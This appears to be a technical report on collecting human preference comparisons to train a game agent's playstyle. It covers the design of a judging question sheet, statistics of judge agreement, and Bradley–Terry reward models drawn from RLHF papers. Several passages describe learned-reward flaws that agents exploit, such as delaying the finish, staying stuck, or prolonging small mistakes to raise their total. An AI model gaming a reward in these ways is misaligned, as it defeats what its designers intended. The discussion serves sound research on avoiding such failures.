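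Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, try to pick pairs of clips that people can tell apart. Their method samples pairs of clips of a robot arm, keeps those with the most movement, and then selects the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. It also encourages the robot to explore rarely visited states that resemble those in preferred clips.

On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, the best version of SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best competing method. In the task of locking a door, it reached almost 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Both parts of the method contributed, so only some of the gain came from better pairs.

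All the labels came from a program that had access to the true reward and picked whichever clip had more of it. No pair is hard for such a program to judge, so these results can't show whether people would find SENIOR's pairs easier. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of the pairs, success with SENIOR's pairs fell in both tasks they tried, so clear pairs would be valuable if they do reduce human mistakes.

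SENIOR's rule favours clips with a lot of movement, so it would tend to leave out clips of an agent pausing at the edge of a pit, which may be the best evidence of a cautious playstyle. A game team could still choose clips by measuring differences between them, but use differences that matter to its own playstyle, such as distance from pits or length of pauses.

*PB2* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) aims to give judges more varied clips to compare. An agent trained on the current reward model tends to produce similar clips, so the method, PB², trains three agents at once. One maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus when a separate network can identify them from the states they visit, but only while their return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the first agent's. Judges then compare clips from different agents.

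These labels were also simulated, but the simulated judge answered at random whenever the true returns of two clips were within a set percentage of each other. With that threshold at 10%, PB² achieved a return of about 750 on a walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA, a method that compares clips from a single agent's recent play. With a judge that made no mistakes, the two methods performed about equally. In a maze task, PB² had the lowest average of five methods after eight labels and the highest from 12 labels onwards, although results varied widely between runs.

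The simulated judge struggled when clips had similar returns, whereas people struggle to compare clips that look similar. A careful run and a fast run might have the same return but still be easy to tell apart. Such pairs are ideal for teaching a style because the judge can't simply choose the more skilful agent.

For the icy grid, the team could start with clips from the careful, fast and star-collecting policies, which differ by design. Later it could add pairs of clips on which the reward models disagree, as long as judges can say when they can't decide.

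### A question sheet for the icy grid

Before starting, each judge plays the game for a few minutes. The program then shows two clips of equal length from the same starting square, and randomises which is on the left. It occasionally includes a check pair with an obvious answer, such as a pair in which one agent stays close to a row of pits while the other keeps to the open ice. It also repeats some pairs to measure how consistent the judges are.

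> Watch both clips together. You can replay either one on its own.
>
> A careful player leaves room for a slip but still gets on with the journey. Judge the player's decisions. Ignore the stars, and ignore whether the player was lucky. Answer for these two clips only, without trying to correct the player.
>
> 1. Which player moves more carefully? *Left / Right / No difference / Cannot tell*
> 2. If you chose left or right, how big is the difference? *Slight / Clear*
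> 3. If you chose "cannot tell", why? *Clip too short / Something was hard to see / Question unclear*
> 4. Does either player look stuck? *Left / Right / Both / Neither*

The second question captures some of the extra information in a score, and the team can drop it if it slows judges down. The fourth lets judges report a stuck agent, so they don't have to decide whether standing still counts as careful.

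"No difference" means that the judge has seen enough and finds the players equally careful. The reward model can treat this answer as half a vote for each clip. Without this option, judges who saw no difference would have to guess, and the model would learn from their guesses.

"Cannot tell" means the judge has no answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave such answers out of their data, but Ni and colleagues define the half-and-half label to mean that two clips are incomparable. Giving "cannot tell" answers that label would teach the model that two players on the ice are equally careful, when the judge may not have seen enough. The team should leave these answers out of training but keep a record of them, since a high count for short clips is a good reason to make the clips longer.

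## How far judgements of playstyle can be relied on

Suppose two judges fill in the question sheet for the icy grid and disagree on one pair in five. One of them may be careless, the clips may be too alike, or the two people may mean different things by "careful". Asking more people helps with some of these problems but not others, so a team should keep four questions apart:

- Does a judge who sees the same pair again make the same choice?
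- Do different judges make the same choice?
- Can judges detect a difference that the team knows is there, for example between two scripted bots that keep different distances from the pits?
- Do judges want the same thing? Two people can agree that one clip is more careful and still disagree about which agent they would rather play with.

Judges can be consistent and agree with one another but still misjudge playstyle. For example, if they all use the rule of picking the slower clip, they will pick it even when the slower agent is stuck.

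### Agreement and chance

Say the two judges choose left or right for 100 pairs and agree on 80 of them. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50, so 80 is less impressive than it sounds. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. If both choose left half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

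Randomising the sides keeps left and right answers roughly balanced, but answers to other questions can be very lopsided. If each judge says nobody looks stuck in 90 of the 100 pairs, they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Agreeing on 80 pairs then gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

If one clip in each pair really is more careful, agreement also tells the team something about accuracy. Assume that both judges are right with the same probability $p$ and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

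$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{0.6}\right) \approx 0.89$$

Each judge is therefore right about 89% of the time and gets about 11 pairs in 100 wrong. (The equation also has a solution at 0.11, for two judges who are nearly always wrong. Agreement alone can't rule that out.)

### Which disagreements are errors

The team can compare how often judges disagree with each other with how often each judge gives a different answer to a repeated pair. Suppose Ana calls an agent careful if it keeps away from pits, while Ben calls it careful if it stops before each move. When they see a pair again, each gives the same answer 95% of the time, but they agree with each other on only 60% of pairs. If they shared one idea of "careful" and differed only through random slips, they would agree on about 95%. Most of their disagreement therefore comes from reading the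 description of the style in two different ways, and the designer needs to choose one.

If Ana and Ben each repeated only 80% of their choices when shown the same pairs again, we could expect them to agree with each other on about 80% at most. The team should then look for clearer clips or collect more answers per pair, because that level of disagreement doesn't suggest that the judges hold different views.

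Whether a consistent judge is wrong depends on who decides what the style is. If the designer defines "careful" as keeping away from pits, Ben's answers are errors, even if he is consistent. If the team is asking players which agent they would like as a partner, neither Ana nor Ben is wrong. Averaging their answers might produce an agent that suits neither of them, so the reward model has to allow for differences between judges.

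### Telling a person from an agent

People's ability to detect a playstyle is easiest to study when researchers know the right answer, as they do for human-likeness, where they know which recording shows a person. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) used the Human Navigation Turing Test, which Devlin and colleagues had proposed. A judge watches side-by-side videos of two characters running to a goal in a 3D combat game, one controlled by a person and the other by an agent. The judge picks the character that moves more like a human would in the real world, explains the choice and says how certain they are.

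The team tested three agents. The symbolic agent receives a compact description of its surroundings, and the hybrid agent also sees an image. Both learned from a reward for reaching the goal quickly without dying. Watching them play, the researchers noticed wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls and spells of oddly slow movement. They then trained a version of the hybrid agent with three extra penalties:

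- a penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set threshold
- a penalty of 0.05 for hitting a wall
- a penalty of 0.01 for covering less than 220 map units between steps.

They also gave this agent finer control over turning, with 14 actions instead of 8. All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill should not have given any of them away.

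The judges came from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each completed six trials with one of the agents.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy in picking the human | 95% confidence interval | Median uncertainty (lower means more certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 | 1.92 |
| Hybrid with penalties and finer turning | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 2.17 |

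The median judge identified the human in five of six trials against the symbolic and hybrid agents, but in only three of six against the agent with penalties. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the confidence interval for judges' accuracy includes 0.5, so only the agent with penalties passed. Judges saw a difference between agents that the usual measure of skill didn't show, and the penalties and finer turning together reduced the median judge's accuracy to chance.

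The interval of 0.50–0.50 looks more precise than it is, partly because a judge's score can only change in steps of one sixth. When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 of the 92 judges at random, the interval averaged 0.44–0.63. All the judges of one agent saw the same six pairs of videos, so recruiting more judges did not test the agent on more gameplay. Since the agent got the penalties and the finer turning together, the study can't show which mattered more.

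### Why judges chose as they did

Two researchers sorted 395 written explanations into categories to find out what the judges had relied on. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to be heading for a goal.

The paper reports a kappa of 0.84 for agreement between the two researchers when they sorted a sample of 53 explanations, and 0.78 on a later sample of 99. These figures don't measure whether the judges agreed about the videos.

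Judges who were right more than 80% of the time about whether a character was human mentioned smoothness about as often as the less accurate judges did. But the accurate judges more often took smooth movement as a sign that a character was human, while the less accurate ones more often took it as a sign that it wasn't. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate judges expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. These judges noticed the relevant feature but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so longer or clearer clips might not have helped them.

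Some judges also answered a different question from the one they were asked. Of the 53 explanations sampled, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about how people move in the real world, and 40 could have been about either. One judge objected that a jump from such a height would badly hurt a real person, while another thought bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player.

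Neither experience with action games in general nor experience with this game predicted accuracy for any of the three agents. The researchers suspect this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in the full game.

Judges' stated certainty was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were equally certain about the symbolic agent and the agent with penalties, although they were usually right about the symbolic agent and at chance on the other. Their median answer for both was close to "somewhat certain". The symbolic agent's videos averaged only 8.3 seconds, against 15.3 for the hybrid's, which may have made judges less sure of correct answers. A team should therefore give confident judges extra weight only if it has checked that they are more accurate.

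A designer can learn from this study whether an agent passes for a person when it runs to a goal, but not how well people can judge whether an agent is careful or aggressive. Those judgements have no correct answer to be checked against.

### Believability in other games

Longer and more complicated footage seems to make detection harder. In *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine*, Yuda, Kamei and colleagues (2021) showed 14 people four clips of fighting-game matches, each between one and just over three minutes long. For each of the eight fighters, viewers said whether a person or a program was in control. They were right 37% of the time, wrong 41% and unsure the rest.

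The ten viewers who occasionally played fighting games gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their definite answers were no more accurate than guessing. The four who never played them must have answered "not sure" about half the time. The researchers also discussed five clips with three experienced players, who identified 8, 6 and 2 of the 10 fighters correctly. Their combined score of 16 out of 30 is about what guessing would produce. The most accurate of the three associated "nice", smooth movement with AI, the opposite of the cue that accurate judges used in the navigation study. Smoothness is a useful clue only if the judge knows whether the particular AI moves more or less smoothly than people do.

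In one match, identical programs controlled both fighters. Of the 14 viewers, six thought one fighter was human and five thought the other was. The researchers cite this match as a sign that consistent judgement is hard, but a difference of one viewer is only noise in a group this small.

A program had less trouble telling the players apart. It compared how often each player used every sequence of three consecutive actions. Recordings of the same person against different opponents were at least 80% similar on average, while recordings of different people averaged 44% to 65%. Telling players apart is easier than judging whether a player is human, but the program's comparison also doesn't depend on memory. Yuda and colleagues found that people struggle to assess many clips and to compare players from matches they didn't watch one after the other. They recommend showing people a few short clips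 and leaving detailed comparisons of style to a program.

Judges can also respond to the level instead of the player. In *Platformer Level Design for Player Believability*, Camilleri, Yannakakis and Dingli recorded two people and two AI agents playing the same 16 levels of a *Super Mario* variant. About 391 people watched pairs of these videos and said which player was more likely to be human, or answered "both" or "neither". They judged 1,605 pairs and expressed a clear preference in 984 (61%).

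Players seemed more human in levels with wide gaps (eight blocks) than in levels with narrow ones (three blocks). The wide gaps may have changed how the players behaved as well as how their play looked. Either way, an agent's human-likeness score depended partly on the level where the team filmed it. A style score could shift in the same way if one ice agent appeared on an easy grid and another on a hard one.

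Unlike in the navigation study, experience with the game helped. People who called themselves good or expert *Super Mario* players distinguished the AI agents from the humans better than novices did. An agent that used a near-optimal search method fooled few of them, while a rule-based agent convinced many novices. Someone who has never played the game may not know which moves are hard for a person, which is a good reason to let judges play first.

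A single judgement of a whole clip also hides changes within it. In *Trace It Like You Believe It*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues had 89 people play one-minute rounds of a shooter against a program, then watch the replay and label how believable their opponent was from moment to moment. Some gave up-or-down labels and others drew a continuous curve. Models trained to predict changes in believability were right 72.5% of the time with the up-or-down labels and 68% with the curves, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is modest, but it suggests that finer scales don't necessarily give a model more to learn from.

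Pacheco and colleagues also removed 6 of the 83 sessions left after basic cleaning because their labels were far from everyone else's. This treats disagreement as error, but an outlier may be either a player who wasn't paying attention or the only one who noticed something. Repeating questions can help distinguish the two, because an inattentive player is unlikely to give the same unusual answers twice.

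None of these studies measured how well judges agree on an agent's playstyle. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found agreement figures only for game quality and for progress through a game, and nothing on whether judges repeat their choices.

The closest evidence comes from *PlaySuite* (2026), in which six people watched 60 gameplay videos and rated the player's progress on a five-level scale. Two raters' scores were within one level of each other in 93% of comparisons, but choosing levels at random would give 52%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two judges, was 0.624. Progress is a fairly factual matter, so it would be unsafe to assume, without measuring, that people agree more on whether play is "careful".

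### What unreliable judges do to an agent

Experiments with human judges are slow, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (*B-Pref*, 2021) wrote programs that imitate the faults of human judges and trained agents on the programs' answers. Each program is given the true reward and compares two clips by their total reward.

| Simulated judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more reward |
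| Noisy | Usually picks the clip with more reward, but is less reliable when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip contains enough reward |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

A single formula covers the noisy judge and the short-sighted one. The probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

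$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps in the clip and $\beta$ sets how reliably the judge picks the better total. The noisy judge has a $\beta$ of 1 and weights all steps equally. It picks a clip that is one point ahead 73% of the time and one that is three points ahead 95% of the time.

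For the short-sighted judge, $\beta$ is effectively infinite and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a step ten steps before the last has only 35% of the last step's weight. If the ice agent passes close to a pit at the start of a 50-step clip, that moment has less than 1% of the final step's weight. Real judges are unlikely to forget this much, but the example shows why risky moments shouldn't always come at the beginning of a clip.

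Lee and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robot tasks with two learning algorithms. The agents generally did well with the perfect, skipping and tying judges, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy ones. On harder tasks, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk, agents did better with the skipping and tying judges than with the perfect judge, who always had to choose. This supports putting "No difference" and "Cannot tell" on the question sheet.

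The mistaken judge was wrong 10% of the time, close to the 11% error rate in the earlier example of two judges with a kappa of 0.6. So judges who appear to agree reasonably well may still make enough mistakes to spoil training. The comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues gave each simulated judge only one fault, and the mistaken judge was as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong answer may do less harm, but they also have several faults at once.

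### When a majority vote helps

One remedy is to show each pair to several judges and keep the majority answer. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

Judges who share a bias gain much less. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the slower agent is stuck, and every judge mistakes this for caution. On the other 80 pairs, each judge is right about 94% of the time, and these errors are independent. Each judge is still right on 75 of the 100 pairs, exactly as before, but the vote now behaves differently:

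| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two judges agree | 63% | 91% |
| A majority of three is right | 84% | 79% |
| A majority of eleven is right | 97% | 80% |

Adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 80%, because they all get the same 20 pairs wrong. The biased judges also agree with each other far more often, so a team that looked only at agreement would prefer them. The believability studies suggest how such a bias might arise. Many judges may expect AI to move more smoothly than people, or assume that a player in a level with wide gaps is human.

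Even when errors are independent, voting reduces the number of pairs a team can label. With 300 answers, a team can label 300 pairs at 75% accuracy, or 100 pairs at 84% by taking the majority of three answers for each. Voting also discards minority preferences when the question is about taste. If 60% of players prefer a careful partner and 40% prefer a bold one, the majority answer can be "careful" for every pair, and the reward model's training labels will then not show that some players prefer a bold partner.

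### Whether a model can replace the judge

A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, could judge thousands of clips overnight. The limited search found no test of how well such a model judges playstyle. Most of the recent evidence is about whether AI-built games work and how good they are.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with two human annotators on 40 pieces of new game content made by AI coding agents. Overall scores correlated at 0.87, and the model ranked the six coding systems in the same order as the annotators did. Agreement was weaker on individual items in the scoring guide, with a kappa of 0.68. The model's results were also stable when 47 submissions were evaluated three times each. Almost all the variation came from differences between submissions, with an intraclass correlation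 of 0.93 out of a possible 1.

*Movie2Game-Bench* (2026) found that model and human scores for whole games correlated at 0.60, agreement on individual items had a kappa of 0.44, and the models scored games 11.1 points higher on average than people did. Each game had only one human questionnaire, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from differences between people. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) also found its model judge slightly more lenient than people, though on a small sample.

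Model judges have more trouble with single comparisons, the data a reward model learns from. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested panels of model judges on AI-generated videos, not games. The panels' combined scores ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.98), but the panels agreed with people on only 73% of individual pairs, and on only 63% when the two videos' scores were close. Errors on single pairs tend to cancel out when averaged over hundreds of videos, so a judge can rank systems well and still give unreliable labels for single pairs.

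Some of that 27% disagreement comes from the people's own errors. If the people were right 89% of the time, as in the kappa example, and all errors were independent, 73% agreement would mean that the panels were right about 80% of the time. Their error rate of about 20% would still be twice that of the mistaken judge in B-Pref. The panels also gave ordinary scores to pairs that people had marked as bad on both sides, so they would be a poor choice for judging whether an agent looks stuck.

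The closest evidence on behaviour is about web browsing. *BrowserArena* (2025) had models compare two agents' attempts at the same task, with ties allowed. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o matched the human label 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it got only the written record of the agents' actions. With only the screen recordings, its agreement fell to 48%, although its reported confidence rose. The sample is small, and newer models may well do better. But how an agent moves is mostly visible in the recording, and GPT-4o was least accurate when it had only recordings to judge from.

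Progress is easier for models to judge from video. In *PlaySuite*, the best models' judgements were within one level of an individual person's in 90% to 92% of comparisons, which is almost as close as people were to each other. The choice of model matters, because two others were within one level in only 77% and 81% of comparisons.

A program should check whatever can be measured directly in the game. *SWE-Game* (2026) tested 1,200 statements about whether parts of a game worked. Checks that ran the game reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on working and on broken parts), compared with 78% for a model watching video. For the icy grid, a program should use the log to measure the agent's distance from the pits.

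A team that wants to use a model to label clips for caution should first test it on pairs of clips that several people have already labelled, to see whether its labels match people's about as often as people's labels match each other's. Until a model passes this test, it is better suited to filtering clips, for example by discarding those in which nothing happens, than to labelling them.

Running one model ten times may cancel out its random variations, but any bias will be there every time, so the runs are not ten independent judgements. Models from different companies may also share biases, so a panel of them needs the same test.

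### Checks to build in

The team can build these checks into every judging session. A session of 60 pairs might contain 40 new pairs, 10 repeats and 10 pairs with a known answer. The checks take up a third of the session, but without them the team can't tell how good the other answers are.

Repeated comparisons should come well after the originals, so that judges don't remember their answers, and the two clips should swap sides. If the clips stay in place, someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent, whereas swapping them makes that person contradict every earlier choice. Ten repeats per judge are too few to measure one judge's consistency precisely, but 20 judges provide 200 in total, which is enough for a useful average.

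To make pairs with known answers, the team can script a bot, adjust how far it stays from the pits, and pair clips from two settings. Some pairs should be obvious, to catch people who aren't paying attention. Others should be about as similar as the real pairs, to show what differences attentive judges can detect. The bot's setting gives a correct answer only if the designer has defined careful play as keeping away from pits. Otherwise the team would fail Ben for using his own definition.

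If seven of the ten known-answer pairs are obvious, a pass mark of six out of those seven would pass about 6% of people who guess and 96% of judges who are right 95% of the time. The team should choose the mark before it sees the results, and exclude all answers from anyone who fails, not just the ones that look odd.

Every judge should see at least 20 of the same new pairs, or the team will have little data for calculating agreement. A few pairs in which both clips show the same agent on different grids would also be useful. If judges consistently find the agent more careful on one grid, either it plays differently there or the grid is influencing their answers. The log of the agent's distance from the pits can help the team tell which.

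## Turning comparisons into a reward

Each comparison from the icy grid records only that a judge found one clip more careful than another. Training needs a number after every step of play, including play that no judge has watched. A reward model supplies that number, but to fit one, the team has to assume how people's choices depend on the quality they are judging. The usual choice is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

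### From choices to scores

Let each clip have a score $R$ for how careful it is. A judge's impression of a clip is its score plus some random error, and the judge picks the clip that makes the stronger impression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the result for errors that follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve: the chance of picking a clip is proportional to $e^R$. With two clips the chances have to add up to 1, so

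$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Lee and colleagues used the same formula to turn known rewards into the answers of simulated judges. Fitting a reward model means running it in reverse, from answers to scores:

$$R_A - R_B = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

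Suppose, again with invented figures, that judges pick the careful agent over the fast one in 75% of comparisons on the icy grid. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If judges pick the star-collecting agent over the fast one in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so we can set the fast agent's score to 0, which puts the star-collecting agent at 0.41 and the careful one at 1.10.

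The scores now predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. The gap between the careful agent's score and the collecting agent's is 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69, which is ln 2, so judges should pick the careful agent in two thirds of comparisons.

The team should check this prediction. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the observed share should fall within about 16 percentage points of the predicted 67% in 19 cases out of 20. If the careful agent wins 55 comparisons out of 100, there's no reason to doubt the model. If it wins only 40, no set of scores fits all three results, and the best the program can do is a compromise:

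| Pair | Judges' choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Careful over fast | 75% | 67% |
| Collecting over fast | 60% | 68% |
| Careful over collecting | 40% | 48% |

Every prediction is off by about 8 points. The scores also make the collecting agent slightly more likely than the careful one to beat the fast agent, when the judges' answers show the opposite. More answers of the same kind won't fix this. The judges may be using different criteria for different pairs, looking at the pits when one agent passes close to them and at something else, such as which agent seems less hurried, when neither does. In that case the team needs to ask a more specific question.

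Preferences can also be circular. Suppose people prefer careful play to fast play, fast play to collecting, and collecting to careful play, each in 60% of comparisons. The best-fitting scores are then all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, so the scores fitted to the team's 300 answers don't favor any of the three styles.

The exact shape of the curve matters much less. Kaufmann and colleagues list several alternatives to the logistic function. Normally distributed errors would give a prediction of 66% for careful against collecting, and a straight line would give 65%.

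### Fitting the scores

In practice most clips appear in only one or two comparisons, so the team can't calculate their scores from percentages. Instead, a neural network predicts the scores from what happens in the clips, and the program adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the judge picked A, 0 if the judge picked B and ½ for "no difference".

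The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. When people compare careful play with fast play, predicting the actual rate of 75% gives an average loss of 0.56 per comparison. Predicting 50%, which favors neither, gives 0.69, and an overconfident 95% gives 0.79.

In the same example, a model with exactly the right scores would always predict that judges prefer the careful agent to the fast one, and it would be right in 75% of comparisons. On the other two pairs it would be right 60% and 67% of the time. Its preference accuracy over the three pairs would therefore be about 67%, and no model could do better. A team that sees 67% on unseen comparisons needs to know how consistent its judges are before it can tell whether the model needs improving.

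The agent needs a reward at each step, not just one for each clip. The standard solution is to have the network predict a reward $\hat r$ for each moment and add these up over the clip:

$$R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. If clips last 50 steps, the gap of 1.10 between careful and fast averages 0.022 per step. Judges never mark which steps account for the gap, so the network has to infer this from many clips. For instance, it can learn to score steps beside a pit lower if they appear more often in the clips that lost. But if slow steps appear mostly in the winning clips, it may learn to reward slowness instead.

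### The method of 2017

Researchers had been learning from comparisons since at least 2011, but mostly in small problems or with features that they had written by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with neural networks in Atari games and simulated robotics. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to maximise the predicted reward.
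2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this play and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The version used in the paper averages several reward models, normally three. It also assumes people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never goes above 95%, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the scores.

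In the Atari experiments, contractors played each game for five minutes and then compared clips, for a total of 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't simply read it. As a baseline, they also trained agents on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

In most of the seven games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 perfect synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer. The curves for human answers come from a single run in each game, so small differences are unreliable.

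In *Qbert*, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on the game's own score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

*Enduro* also provided an early example of teaching a playstyle. The ordinary instructions were to pass as many cars as possible. In a second version, called "even mode", the better clip was the one where the agent neither passed other cars nor let them pass. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this. At the contractors' usual three to five seconds per answer,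 1,300 comparisons take between one and two hours.

The researchers taught two simulated robots new behaviours in the same way. One learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons and the other learned to run on one leg from 800, each in less than an hour.

These results are encouraging for anyone who has a style in mind but no formula for it. However, the researchers gave all the feedback for the new behaviours themselves, knowing what they wanted and how the algorithm worked. They also judged success by watching the agents, and published videos but did not measure how closely the agents followed the intended style.

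People also have to keep comparing clips during training. When the researchers used only answers from the beginning of training, the reward model captured just part of what people wanted. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and its rallies went on endlessly. If the reward model for the icy grid is trained only on clips of beginners, it could fail in a similar way once the agent improves.

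*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early extension, added recordings of expert play to the start of training. An agent that explores at random visits few parts of the game, so its clips are too alike for it to learn much from them. Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but researchers have questioned what it assumes about people, starting with the idea that they judge a clip by adding up rewards.

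### What a sum of rewards leaves out

Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips the reward model predicts people will prefer, or how strongly. Suppose the reward model for the icy grid overestimates each step's reward by 0.02. Two 50-step clips each gain 1 point, so the gap between them stays the same. But whole games differ in length. The fast agent's 10-step run gains 0.2, while the collecting agent's 45-step run gains 0.9. An agent could gain even more by never crossing the finish line.

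In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that this affects any game that can end early, and report that it badly damaged the learned rewards in their experiments. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent. A team can also include clips in which the agent reaches the line partway through, and count the reward for every later step as zero. The clips in a pair then contain different numbers of rewarded steps, so a reward model that sets rewards too high makes worse predictions, and training corrects it.

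Adding up rewards for separate moments is also a poor way to recognise a pause. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues took four consecutive Atari frames as input, or about a quarter of a second. Suppose judges like the way the ice agent stops at the edge of a pit, and the model learns to give 0.02 for each step spent standing there. A ten-step pause earns 0.2, but an agent stuck for 500 steps earns 10. To tell the two apart, the reward model needs memory of what came before. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several models with such memory, including one built on a transformer, a type of network that reads a whole sequence at once.

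Knox and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. They propose that people judge clips by regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions, rather than by the sum of rewards. In their example, one clip shows a speeding car heading straight for a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows it escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Under the regret model, the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

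This matters for a cautious style. For example, a player might choose between a safe route worth 0 points and a risky one that is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a prize, which is 9 points in one game and 11 in another. The risk is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Judges who go by results will rank a win above the safe route and the safe route above a loss in both games, so if they never make mistakes, their answers can't reveal whether the risk was worth taking. Judges who go by decisions will prefer the risky clips, won or lost, when the prize is 11, and the safe clip when it is 9.

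Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, answers based on regret always identify a reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on sums sometimes don't. (Random mistakes can actually help in the gamble, because people make fewer of them when the gap is large, so the mistakes carry information about its size.)

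They also tested the idea on people, using the delivery game with known point values. Removing participants who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum model and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave people's choice a probability of about 57%, and the sum model about 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle better placed.

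The regret model's advantage mattered most when data was scarce. With between 18 and 91 comparisons, its learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often than the sum model's. With 181 or more, rewards from both models always led to near-optimal play. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum model, which did worse than random movement without them.

This is good evidence that people consider more than the sum of rewards, at least in a simple game where they know what everything is worth. It is weaker evidence that a game studio should switch models, because calculating regret requires knowing the best possible play under the learned reward, which changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. That is feasible on a small grid but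 much harder in a 3D game.

If a team uses the sum model when its judges are assessing decisions, the reward model learns something closer to a penalty for each action, equal to how much worse that action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mismatch. In principle, the mismatch is harmless because perfect play has no penalties and therefore the highest total. But if the model scores every step slightly too high, an agent may get a higher total by making small mistakes for as long as possible than by playing perfectly.

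A simpler precaution is to choose clips on which the two ways of judging agree. For example, if a clip continues past the moment the agent starts sliding towards a pit, it will usually show the consequences of the bad decision, and a model that adds up rewards can learn from them.

### When judges differ

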